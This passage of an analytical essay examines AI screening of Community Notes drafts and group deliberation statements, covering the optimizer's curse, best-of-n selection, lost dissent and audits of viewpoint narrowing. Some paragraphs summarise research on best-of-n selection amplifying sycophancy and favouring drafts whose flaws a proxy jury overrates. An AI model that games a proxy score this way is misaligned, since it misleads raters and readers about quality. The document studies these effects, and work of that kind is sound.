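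The small number of ratings, about five per note (1,008 across 200 notes), may have made this worse. It makes no difference in the published formula, which applies the penalty to every rating. But if an implementation applies the penalty once per note, a note with five ratings ends up with a score closer to zero than it would with fifty. De and colleagues do not report how far the penalty lowered the Supernotes' scores. From their description, the existing notes also seem to have kept scores based mostly on ratings from X, so 0.32 and 0.24 may not be fully comparable.

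The participants differed from the raters in the training data too. They were paid and had to rate the notes they saw, while volunteers on X choose what to rate. The network may also systematically overrate language models' polished style, which would raise its predictions for all drafts, not only the winner.

The gap cannot be attributed to any one of these causes. In the worked example, the penalty would reduce the true score from 0.39 to about 0.34, close to the 0.32 in the experiment. But if the drafts' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.05, a draft picked for its predicted score of 0.44 would have a true score of 0.32 even without the penalty.

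Two checks would help separate the causes. De and colleagues could recalculate the jury's scores with the full Community Notes algorithm and only five jurors per note, without collecting new human ratings. They could also ask people to rate random drafts from posts chosen without the entry rule. Those drafts would not have been selected for high predicted scores, so the optimizer's curse could not explain any gap that remained.

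### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average before using it, moving less reliable estimates further. In the worked example, the operator would halve each draft's distance from 0.30, so a prediction of 0.48 becomes 0.39. To expect a true score of 0.40, the operator would need a prediction of 0.50. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged if all predictions are equally reliable. Otherwise, a draft with a slightly lower but more reliable prediction can move into first place. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply the same principle to online experiments, where companies tend to launch the changes with the most flattering results.

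The correction requires estimates of s and e, which standard measures of model quality do not supply. The Supernotes network predicts held-out ratings well and its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning answers it gives a 70 per cent chance occur about 70 per cent of the time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that accuracy, calibration and the use of held-out data do not rule out false gains when the same model guides a choice and estimates its benefit. An operator therefore needs fresh human ratings of the chosen drafts. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and final versions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about six percentage points.

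### How far more drafts can help

Writing more drafts has diminishing returns even when the errors are well behaved. In the table, going from 100 drafts to 1,000 raises the winner's true score by less than 0.03. More drafts can also lower it. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends on the type of error. If errors are normally distributed and of constant size, more candidates keep helping. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the benefit levels off, but the winner is still better than a random candidate. If extreme errors are more common still, as in Student's t distribution, the top score eventually reflects little except error, and the winner is no better than a random candidate. If errors are largest for poor candidates, the winner can be worse than a random one.

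The Supernotes pipeline for fact-checking notes checks that a link works but not that the source supports the claim, so a confident, neutral draft with an unsupported claim could get a high score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that best-of-n selection can only pick from what the writing model produces, so the chance of finding a rare flaw depends on how often the model produces it and how many drafts it writes. If one draft in 100 has a flaw that the jury overrates, a set of three drafts has about a 3 per cent chance of containing such a draft, and a set of 100 has about a 63 per cent chance. Selection can also favour undesirable styles. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-n makes an undesirable trait more common whenever the trait is overrepresented among the highest-scoring candidates.

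The evidence so far does not suggest that such failures are widespread. In tests on real sets of AI answers, Gui and colleagues found that performance rarely declined as the number of candidates grew, and did so only in programming tasks. Those tasks have checkable answers, however, and the tests did not involve human ratings. For notes, the best evidence is still the Supernotes follow-up, where the jury's choice from 100 drafts beat a random one 61.5 per cent of the time.

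Preference rates of this kind may be the most favorable measure of best-of-n selection. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that the method is close to optimal for win rate, which is how often the chosen output beats an alternative, although earlier work had found it suboptimal for average quality. Community Notes publishes a note only if it reaches a fixed score, so a jury can have a good win rate and still select drafts that mostly fall short of that score.

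It would be convenient to predict the benefit of a jury from a small set of human ratings before generating a large number of drafts. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, developed a method for this and tested it on summaries, translations and stories. They measure the strength of selection by how far it shifts the mix of texts away from the original mix. For best-of-n selection without ties, the strength is

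$$d = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choi and colleagues' forecasts worked well up to d = 0.10, the limit of the range they checked. Choosing the better of two texts already gives d = 0.19, the best of three gives 0.43, and the best of 100 gives 3.6. Only four of the 2,101 best-of-n cases they examined fell within the range. Outside it, they recommend weaker selection or a direct test of the selection rule.

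Gui and colleagues offer one direct test. They use half of the data to check whether the highest-scoring candidates are worse than average and, if so, to choose a limit on n. They then use the other half to check whether the limit helps. Applying this test to a simulated jury would require human ratings of the drafts it scores highest, including those that came second or third.

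## Shortlisting statements before a group votes

Readers can check a Community Note against its source, but no source settles whether a country should lower its voting age to 16. A group that wants a joint statement on such a question can judge the candidates only by its members' approval. If a model chooses which statements the members see, no one can use outside facts to check whether it left out a better one.

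The most thoroughly tested system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to write statements that people with different opinions can jointly endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

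### From five opinions to four statements

A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another directly. Each member privately writes a paragraph with their opinion on the question. A language model, which DeepMind trained on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, then reads all the opinions and writes 16 drafts of a group statement. The figure of 16 appears in *Habermas Machine*, a forum summary that draws on the paper's supplement, and in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of the voting step.

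A second, much smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. Tessler and colleagues call it a *personalised reward model*, although every member gets the same model. It is personalised only in that it reads one member's opinion at a time, along with the question and a draft, and returns a score. DeepMind trained it on rankings that earlier participants had given to sets of four statements, after splitting each ranking into pairs. If drafts A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the predicted probability that the member prefers A is

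$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}$$

so a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the observed choices as well as possible.

The system then holds a simulated election. It turns each member's scores into a ranking, which discards how strongly the member would dislike a draft. The *Schulze method*, a rule for counting ranked votes, compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that a majority prefers to every other draft wins. If there is no such draft, the method compares chains of pairwise victories. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

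The whole procedure runs four times, so the group sees four winning statements out of 64 drafts. The members rank these four, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the members' actual rankings. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers votes that other deliberation tools collect directly.

Like Supernotes, this method uses a simulated jury, but its jurors represent the people who will actually vote, and each juror is based on a paragraph that person wrote instead of two numbers.

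Each member then writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to generate revised statements. These go through the same kind of selection before the members rank them. Finally, the members choose between the first winner and the revised winner. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

### How participants judged the statements

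Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one person in each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

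That comparison mixes the quality of the writing with the quality of the selection. Three further cohorts, with 1,692 participants, tested versions of the system with parts removed. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) later concluded that the simulated election, which hides most of the drafts, contributed most to the high endorsement. The election could still lose many approvals, because a screen can pick much better statements than chance and still miss the best one.

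Critiques also helped. Between 64 and 68 per cent of choices in the three cohorts favoured the revised statement over the first winner. People might prefer a statement simply because they have worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 participants. All of them wrote critiques, but only one of two versions of the system received them. Groups ranked that version's statements higher.

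The statements may also have changed what people thought. Groups became less divided after deliberation, as the gap between the shares of a group on either side of an issue widened by about eight percentage points. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. The gap did not change in a separate cohort whose members read one another's opinions without any group statement. A shortlist can therefore affect people's opinions as well as which text wins, because a different statement might have moved them towards a different position.

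Shared errors would be easiest to see when many groups discuss the same questions. Tessler and colleagues held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and every group discussed the same nine issues. On five of them, opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for making asylum easier to obtain, for example, rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Good deliberation could explain these shifts, but so could the use of the same models to write and filter every group's statements. The researchers found no significant link between groups' shifts and the share of statements that leaned towards agreement. This is some evidence against a slanted model, but they tested only the direction of the statements people saw, so they could have missed an argument or compromise that the screen kept removing.

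### Minority views

Tessler and colleagues also measured how much the statements drew on each side's opinions. They used embeddings to place every text on a line from agreement to disagreement, then estimated how much weight the majority's and minority's positions had in a statement's position. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, but more than their share, 0.36, in the revised ones.

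This is good evidence that the system did not routinely ignore minorities. It is weaker evidence about the simulated election, because the drafting model could have written drafts that favoured the minority to varying degrees, and the election could then have removed the most favourable ones. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest applying the same measure to the full set of drafts. They also report that the system did nothing to make the drafts diverse beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

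Chooi and colleagues object that the weights are only averages, while the Schulze method does not protect a minority in any particular group. Suppose three of five members slightly prefer draft A to all the others, and the other two rank it last. A beats every other draft by three votes to two and wins, however much the two dislike it.

They propose that a coalition should be able to block a draft if its members all prefer a large enough share of the drafts to it. The larger the coalition, the smaller the share required. In a group of five, the share must be more than 80 per cent for one member and more than 60 per cent for two. With 16 drafts, one member would have to prefer at least 13 others, and two members would have to prefer at least the same ten. The two who ranked A last could therefore block it. The drafts that no coalition can block form the *proportional veto core*.

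The same approach helps to show whether 16 drafts are enough. Chooi and colleagues allow a tolerance ε, an extra share of the drafts that a coalition must prefer before it can block one. They prove that at least a share ε of everything the drafting model might write then lies in the core. If the tolerance is 0.1, the chance that 16 independent drafts all fall outside the core is at most 0.9¹⁶, or 19 per cent. For 64 drafts it is at most about 0.1 per cent. The chance may be much lower in practice. However, even if the set contains a draft in the core, the election may not pick it. In the worst case, the number of drafts needed to find one reliably grows with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance roughly quadruples that number. In simulations with preferences written by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements well outside the core.

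A fairer counting rule would still depend on the predicted rankings. DeepMind trained the system on data from 2,110 people recruited through an online platform, too few of them over 65. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a reward model may mispredict the preferences of people from underrepresented groups or people who struggle to put their views into words. In a group of five, mispredicting one member's ranking can reverse a three-to-two vote, and it can do so in all four simulated elections because each uses the same model and the same paragraph from that member.

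### Other systems that predict votes first

Fish and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, turned the opinions of 100 people into a slate of five statements, so that every view did not have to compete for a single place. A language model predicts whether each person would approve a statement they have not seen, and writes statements intended to please particular groups of people. The slate should satisfy a standard of proportional representation. One such standard, *justified representation*, would require that if 20 of the 100 people all approve some statement, the slate contains a statement that at least one of them approves.

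A slate can include opposing statements, so a minority can get a place without persuading everyone else. As Chooi and colleagues note, the individual statements therefore need not express common ground. The guarantee applies to predicted approvals, so a slate can satisfy it and still leave out a group whose views the model predicted wrongly. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) presents a successor called PROSE. The accuracy of the model's answers also limits what PROSE can guarantee.

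*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya et al., 2025) describes collective dialogues with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Participants write responses to a question and vote on a small sample of one another's responses. A model infers the missing votes, and a bridging rule picks the responses most likely to represent common ground. A language model then condenses these into collective statements, and participants hold a final vote on them.

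The inferred votes decide which responses reach the final stage, so this system also screens. It mixes predictions with real votes, which makes it easier to audit than the Habermas Machine, whose 60 unseen drafts have no votes. An operator can hide some of the real votes, predict them and check the errors, including those on responses that the bridging rule later rejects.

Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, has published software that openly uses a simulated jury. According to the documentation, which Cosla has republished with its own version of the tools, the software generates propositions from survey answers and ranks them by how likely they are to win broad agreement, and operators can then use the top ones in a poll. By default the jury runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model. Tessler and colleagues found that their specially trained reward model outperformed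 Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model that they had only prompted. Newer models may have closed this gap, but operators should test that before relying on the default.

The public record is less clear about Jigsaw's own consultations. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* explains that participants in We the People, a project with the polling organisation Napolitan Institute, voted on propositions that AI had generated from their conversations. Neither that page nor the software documentation specifies whether a simulated jury chose the propositions. The first round involved more than 2,400 Americans, five from each congressional district, and 94 per cent felt represented in the conversation, according to the Napolitan Institute (2025). However, participants can feel represented without knowing which propositions never reached the vote.

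In a Chattanooga pilot run with Jigsaw and Change.org, AI identifies the residents' proposals with the broadest support before a group of residents works them into policy, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of such projects. Here too, an auditor would need to know whether "support" means votes people cast or votes a model predicted.

### How a shortlist can decide a vote

Economists call control over the options *agenda-setting power*. In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled an authority that proposes a budget to voters, who either accept it or get a fixed fallback budget. Suppose the decisive voter wants to spend 100, the fallback is 60, and the voter prefers whichever figure is closer to 100. An authority that wants the largest possible budget can propose 139. The voter accepts, because 139 is 39 away from the ideal and 60 is 40 away. If the fallback were 20,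 the authority could get 179. The authority can therefore get a budget far above what the decisive voter wants, even when the vote is free and the count is honest.

A screener can have a similar effect by making errors, even if it has no preference about the outcome. This effect is also harder to notice, because members of a deliberating group can't easily ask for a statement that nobody has shown them, whereas a voter offered 139 can still say that 100 would be better.

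In an invented example, a group has two camps, and each statement's score is its approval in the camp that likes it less. The statement with the highest score wins. A screener predicts the scores of three statements and shortlists two.

| Statement | Predicted approval in the less favourable camp | Actual approval | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 62% | Yes |
| Q | 66% | 58% | Yes |
| R | 52% | 71% | No |

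People approve both P and Q, and P wins. R would have won by nine points if they had seen it. No one could tell this from the vote, because both shortlisted statements have majority support in both camps and the screener ranked them correctly.

The operator can compare predictions with results only for the shortlisted statements, P and Q. Both predictions were eight points too high, so the obvious correction is to subtract eight points from every prediction. This would make the predictions for P and Q more accurate, but it would lower the prediction for R from 52 to 44, even further from the true 71.

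A reward model could plausibly underrate a statement like R. It predicts a member's reaction from an opinion written before deliberation, which may not indicate how that person would react to a new compromise. In an example from the forum summary, a group discussed compulsory voting, and the Habermas Machine suggested that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout. No member had mentioned this idea, but the group chose that statement. The screen evidently let this compromise through, but the example shows that the original opinions are an incomplete guide to what a group might accept.

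### Can critiques restore what the screen removed?

Defenders of such systems can reply that someone always has to shortlist. At about 126 words each, 64 drafts would total about 8,000 words, too much to read and rank in a 15-minute round. Human moderators shortlist too. The mediators in Tessler and colleagues' experiment each offered the group one statement, and nobody recorded the versions they considered and dropped. Independent judges found no significant difference between the human and AI statements in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

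On this evidence, replacing an amateur mediator with the Habermas Machine does not leave a group worse off. The AI system is also easier to audit, because an operator can save every rejected draft with its predicted rankings. The comparison is less reassuring when one model serves thousands of groups, because its blind spots, like ClaimOpinion's, would be the same in every group.

The critique round is a stronger reply, since it lets members object to what they see. If 38 per cent of a camp reject P because it ignores the cost of a policy, they can write that in their critiques, and the revised statement can address it. The increase in minority weight from 0.29 to 0.36 suggests that this happens. The critique round works best when members already know what is missing.

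It works less well if people would like R because of an arrangement nobody in the group has thought of. People who approve of P have little reason to look for something else, and those who reject it can describe their objection without arriving at R. The revision also starts from the winning statement. In the session on compulsory voting, the second-round statements changed only minor details of the first winner, although a single session can't show how common that is. Even if a critique leads the drafting model to write R, R must go through another simulated election, where the same misjudgement could remove it again.

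The experiments on critiques don't test this possibility. They compare revised statements with the first winner, or with revisions made without critiques, but never with the drafts the group didn't see. A group could revise P, at 62 per cent, into a statement at 67 per cent, prefer the revision by a wide margin, and still end up below R.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose showing members the reward model's predictions so they can correct mistakes during deliberation. In the example, this would help only if the display included rejected statements. Members who saw only the predictions for P and Q could correct both, but R would still be off the list.

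## Finding which viewpoints the screen removes, and keeping them

Statement R would have won the vote if people had seen it. This is the clearest kind of loss, and an operator who wants to know how a screen affects the range of views has to distinguish it from two other kinds.

### Three kinds of loss

In an invented example, a post claims that crime in a city has doubled under its new mayor. An AI writes 40 draft notes with four framings. Some give the official total, which rose by 8 per cent. Some point out that the post's chart starts in an unusually quiet year. Others explain that the police changed how they record offences, and a few say the claim is true of one district, where reports did double. A screener passes eight drafts and rejects 32.

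Most of the 32 may be *correct rejections*, drafts that people would have turned down and learned nothing from. Some may be lost approvals. The rest are *lost dissent*, drafts that would have failed but still improved the outcome. A note about the one district might never win over both sides, but it might lead a rater to look harder at the citywide figure, or another contributor to write a better note that includes both numbers.

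Approval rates never show the loss of a dissenting draft that raters would have rejected, because every measure that compares the screener with the human verdict counts the removal as a success. Removing the draft raises the screener's precision and leaves its recall unchanged, since recall covers only drafts that raters would approve. Sending the draft to raters anyway would only confirm the rejection. The draft's value lies in its effect on other notes, so the operator has to compare whole posts. For example, the operator could show raters the dissenting draft on a random half of posts, then check whether the best final note is more accurate and scores higher on that half.

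There is some evidence that dissent is useful. Supernotes consisted entirely of material from notes that had not won approval, and participants usually preferred them to the best existing note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* examined 285 revisions that took up at least one suggestion in X's Collaborative Notes, where people suggest changes to an AI draft. Helpfulness scores rose most after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim, controlling for the draft's starting score and the number of suggestions. The sample is small, and because the suggestions weren't randomly assigned, the most promising drafts may have attracted the best challenges. The study also covered suggested changes to a draft rather than rival notes.

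Failed notes can do harm too. In October 2025, a proposed note falsely claimed that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never won approval, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) in *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). The case for keeping dissent therefore applies only to dissent that has passed a factual check.

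### How a screen narrows the pool

A screener can penalise unfamiliar framings even if its predictions are unbiased. Suppose drafts in two framings are equally good. In each framing, true helpfulness scores average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and about 67 drafts in 1,000 score 0.40 or more. The screener was trained on thousands of notes in the first framing, and its predictions explain 80 per cent of the variation in their scores. It was trained on few notes in the second, where its predictions explain only 20 per cent.

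When the screener has little information about a draft, its best prediction is close to the average. About 47 in 1,000 drafts in the familiar framing therefore get a predicted score of at least 0.40, compared with about one in 2,500 in the unfamiliar framing. Each prediction is reasonable, but the screen removes almost all the good drafts in the unfamiliar framing. Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse has the same side effect, since it moves unreliable estimates further towards the average. Rejected drafts also get no ratings, so the screener has little chance to improve. The size of the effect on real notes depends on the screener's accuracy within each framing, which overall accuracy figures don't show.

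Simulated raters also vary less than real ones. In the Supernotes jury, two jurors with the same leniency and rater factor can disagree only by chance, never because one knows more about the subject.

This matters most when the people who rate a note differ from raters in general. People who rate a note about fuel prices in Lagos are more likely than most to know the city, while a simulated jury drawn from all raters reflects the average reaction. A draft that relies on local knowledge could therefore do badly with the jury but well with its actual raters. *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, a study based on interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers, reports a related worry that AI systems built in one part of the world can misread politics, culture and language elsewhere. The interviews were about AI note writers in general, so they make it plausible that simulated juries have this problem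 but do not test whether they do.

The damage grows when many writers share a screener. Suppose five writers each draft a note in the same framing, and each has a separate screener that rejects this framing 80 per cent of the time. If the screeners' errors are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one note gets through. If all five use one screener whose decisions depend on the framing and not the wording, the chance is 20 per cent. Community Notes falls between these two cases. Writers have their own prompts and checks, but all must satisfy ClaimOpinion to qualify, and the independent writer in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* also used it to filter finished notes.

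Finally, writers learn to draft notes that pass. Li and Bakker refined their writer over about a month by looking for recurring faults in its notes, and X trained CN Grok on what raters had found helpful. Li and colleagues had expected notes to converge on one inoffensive style, and they suggested also rewarding novelty in style or framing.

The field data fit this prediction but do not establish it. In Li and Bakker's comparison on the same posts, raters who had reservations about a note tagged it as argumentative or biased 15 per cent of the time for AI notes and 22 per cent for human ones. The lower rate is mostly good, but it does not measure how similar the AI notes are to one another. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found that the seven most prolific AI writers had similar records. More than 86 per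 cent of the verdicts on each one's notes were Helpful, while the share for human writers ranged from near zero to 100 per cent. Some of that contrast comes from sample size, because a writer with only two or three verdicts can easily have an extreme record.

### Measuring the narrowing

An operator can measure narrowing by labelling each draft's framing and counting the drafts with each framing before and after the screen. In the crime example, the counts might be as follows.

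| Framing | Drafts | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official total | 16 | 6 | 37.5% |
| Misleading start year | 12 | 2 | 16.7% |
| Change in recording | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| True of one district | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 40 | 8 | 20% |

The *effective number of framings* reduces each column to one figure. If p_k is the share of drafts in framing *k*, it is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

N is 4 when four framings are equally common, and it approaches 1 as one framing becomes dominant. Before screening, the framings have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The squares of these shares add up to 0.30, so N is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. After screening, two framings remain, with shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and N falls to 1.6.

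The screener accounts for only part of the fall, because eight drafts picked at random would also tend to miss a rare framing. A fairer comparison is the average N for random draws of eight from these 40, which is 2.8. A random draw would produce 1.6 or less about once in 60 tries. That suggests the screener had an effect on this post, but an operator who audits hundreds of posts will see some results like this by chance and should combine the counts across posts.

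Pass rates by framing show which framings the screen removes most often. A pass rate of zero, as with the eight drafts about recording practices, doesn't prove that the screen made a mistake, because human raters might have rejected them all too. But it shows the operator which rejected drafts most need human ratings.

The labels need checking as well. The study of Collaborative Notes shows one way to do this, although it labelled suggestions, not framings. Two researchers developed the categories on 100 suggestions and tested them on 100 new ones. A language model then labelled the rest. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the intent of a suggestion, kappa was 0.88 between the two researchers, and 0.78 and 0.85 between them and the model. For how specific a suggestion was, kappa with the model was only 0.64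 and 0.61. An operator should also avoid using the screening model to label framings, since it may confuse the same framings in both jobs.

Pass rates can look fair because the writer has already adapted to the screener. Suppose the writer drops the two framings that always fail and now writes 30 drafts with the official total and 10 about the start year. The screener passes six of the first and two of the second. Both framings have a pass rate of 20 per cent, and N is 1.6 before and after screening. The audit finds no narrowing, although raters see the same mix as they did before the writer adapted. To detect this, the operator has to track the range of drafts over time and compare it with notes by people who have never used the screener.

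### Coverage on Community Notes

Human writers on X provide such a comparison. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, among posts with a Helpful note, 42 per cent had only AI notes, 30 per cent had only human notes and 28 per cent had both. They infer that on the AI-only posts, human contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write an alternative.

They are partly right, since each of those notes won support from both sides. But raters can approve a note and still have something to add, and some of them have not yet earned the right to write notes. Perhaps no human would have looked at the post without the AI note, in which case the note adds information without displacing anything. Or the early note may have deterred someone who would have written a different one. Indicator suggested in early 2026 that AI writers might weaken people's incentive to contribute.

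Evidence on deterrence is mixed. R Street found that human writers kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output rose from 93 notes in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026. That counts against a general loss of motivation among human writers, but the study ends before AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes.

Later figures are less reassuring, because they suggest that human writers get at least a sixth fewer notes approved than they did a year earlier. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes grew by 86 per cent between September 2025, just before the first AI writer joined, and September 2026. By DiResta's figures, X's own AI accounts wrote 55 per cent of Helpful notes in September 2026. If humans wrote 100 Helpful notes a day at the start, the total is now 186, of which everyone except X writes about 84. Deterrence could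 explain the fall, but so could raters spending more of their time on AI notes, or volunteers leaving for unrelated reasons.

Overall coverage is still much wider than before, and readers who would otherwise have seen no note benefit from an AI-only one. The concern about lost viewpoints applies to posts where a human would have written something different. X could estimate how common these posts are by holding back AI notes for a few hours on a random sample of posts and counting the human notes that appear. This would slow corrections on the sampled posts.

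Human notes also show some of what the screen misses. In the largest feed, the Notable Post Model, which selects which posts the Community Writer considers, dropped 24 per cent of the posts on which a human's note was rated Helpful. It dropped 8 per cent in the next feed and 2 per cent in the one after that. These are plausibly lost approvals, though an AI note on the same post might not have been rated Helpful, and the post could return in a smaller feed.

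The view that a post is not misleading is missing from AI notes even before screening. Human writers label the post as not misleading in about 18 per cent of their notes, but AI writers never do, probably because X's interface gives them no way to, according to R Street. Raters often hold this view. In half of their Not Helpful ratings on AI notes, they said the note wasn't needed, compared with 42 per cent for human notes.

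R Street also found that AI and human writers covered different subjects. AI writers cited manipulated media in 39 per cent of their notes, compared with 13 per cent for human writers, but largely ignored the cryptocurrency scams that many human notes flag. AI notes did better on politics, a divisive subject, where 15.8 per cent became Helpful, compared with 5.7 per cent of human notes. R Street sorted notes by keywords, so the topic categories are approximate.

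AI and human notes differ more sharply in the sources they cite. In Li and Bakker's sample, 7.7 per cent of AI notes cited Reuters, compared with 1.6 per cent of human notes. Only 4.2 per cent of AI notes cited posts on X, compared with 18.7 per cent of human notes. Established outlets are often the better choice, and the AI notes' sources had higher reliability ratings. However, a writer that prefers such outlets will find less to say about an event that so far only a witness's post has recorded.

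These preferences may also affect who benefits. On a scale from 0 to 1, Li and Bakker's AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. This result comes from a single AI writer, and the effect of its drafting cannot be separated from the effect of its filtering. Still, it gives auditors a reason to report results for each side as well as the bridging score.

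Language is harder to assess from public figures. Indicator reported in May 2026 that AI contributors' languages and topics reflected how their operators had set them up. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, a fact-checker in Southeast Asia said that notes rarely appeared in the region, so some gaps predate AI screening. Operators should count drafts and pass rates separately for each language, because a good pass rate in English can hide a language in which nothing passes.

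### What it costs to keep more viewpoints

A more varied selection takes no more time to rate if the number of places stays the same. R Street assumes that a rating takes 1.5 minutes, so the ten ratings a note needs to become Helpful take 15 minutes of volunteers' time. The AI notes in its data collected about 55 ratings each, which would take roughly 80 minutes. The table shows four ways to fill the eight places in the crime example, and each requires at least 80 ratings, or two hours.

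| Selection rule | Places per framing | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted scores | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 1.6 |
| Two reserved places | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2.9 |
| Proportional to drafts | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3.6 |
| Equal places per cluster | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4.0 |

The last rule follows Li and colleagues' prescreening proposal, in which a system would first group nearly identical notes. This could save time. If five versions of one argument would each attract 55 ratings, showing only one would save 220 ratings, or five and a half hours. Li and colleagues suggest the idea as a research direction and report no test of it. Grouping has to happen before the screener rejects anything, or there will be nothing left in the rarer groups. It also has to compare arguments as well as wording, because a crude method would treat "Crime rose by 8 per cent" and "crime did not rise by 8 per cent" as duplicates.

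*Reserved places* are easier to add to an existing system. The operator keeps most places for the drafts with the highest predictions and gives a few to framings that would otherwise have none. If the reserved places are extra, two of them add at least 30 minutes of rating time per post, or nearly three hours if each draft gets 55 ratings. If they replace other drafts, fewer drafts are approved. A writer that submits one note per post can instead reserve a share of its posts for these framings.

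On X, reserving submissions for neglected framings reduces a writer's quota, because the quota depends on its hit rate. For example, a writer with a hit rate of 20 per cent may submit 500 notes a day and ends up with 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes. If it reserves a tenth of its submissions for neglected framings, where the hit rate is 5 per cent, its overall rate falls to 18.5 per cent. With the same quota, its net total would fall by seven or eight. But the lower rate also cuts its quota to 410 notes a day, so the net total drops to 76. X could remove most of this penalty by leaving a small, declared share of reserved notes out of the hit rate.

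Another remedy is to loosen the thresholds where users have asked for notes, as the Community Writer already does. In June, 4,969 posts in its smallest feed had a draft but no submitted note. Rating one note on each would have taken about 1,240 hours over four weeks at ten ratings per note, or 6,800 hours at 55. In the largest feed, it would take about 17,000 hours at ten ratings per note. Looser thresholds should recover lost approvals for fairly little rating time, but they favour the concerns of people who request notes. They would do little for a small language community whose posts attract few requests, or for a framing that scores badly everywhere.

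A proportional rule gives each viewpoint places according to its size, so the operator has to decide how to measure size. If the rule counts drafts, a writer can win places by producing more of them, which is easy for an AI system. Counting the people who would support each draft is fairer, but it relies on predicted votes, as Fish and colleagues' slates do. Proportional rules also suit slates better than notes, because a one-sided note on X will normally use up ratings and still fail.

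An operator may not need a vote to preserve dissent that the screen removes. The operator could show the rejected framings to the people or models writing the next draft, which requires no ratings. Collaborative Notes do something similar by letting raters propose changes. They mostly cover posts that attract no ordinary notes from humans or AI. They reach Helpful status less often than ordinary notes and take longer to get a verdict, largely because too few people rate them.

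## Checking whether raters judge differently once weak items are gone

The comparisons so far assume that a note gets the same rating whatever other notes the rater has seen. Suppose a note has a good source but leaves out some context, and half of the raters mark it helpful. Once a screener has removed the sloppier notes, the same raters might judge this one more harshly because it is now among the weakest they see. Or they might check it less carefully because the notes they see are nearly always sound. In either case, approval rates before and after screening would reflect different standards.

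Psychologists have found both reactions in experiments with coloured dots, research proposals and X-ray images. None of the experiments tested people who rate notes, so they can suggest what to look for but not how large the effect would be.

### Judging an item by its neighbours

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed *range-frequency theory*, which holds that people judge an item by its place among the other items they have encountered. *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a study of satisfaction with payments, writes the judgement of item *i* as

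$$J_i = w\,R_i + (1-w)\,F_i$$

R_i is the item's position between the worst and best items, and F_i is its rank. Both run from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight people give to the range.

In an invented example, a rater sees ten notes with qualities from 1 to 10, and *w* is 0.5. The note of quality 6 is five-ninths of the way up by both measures, so the rater judges it at 0.56. If a screener removes every note below 5, the same note is second worst of six and its judgement falls to 0.20. If the screener misses one note of quality 1, the range is as wide as before and the judgement rises to 0.44, so a few bad notes can stop a rater's standard from rising too far.

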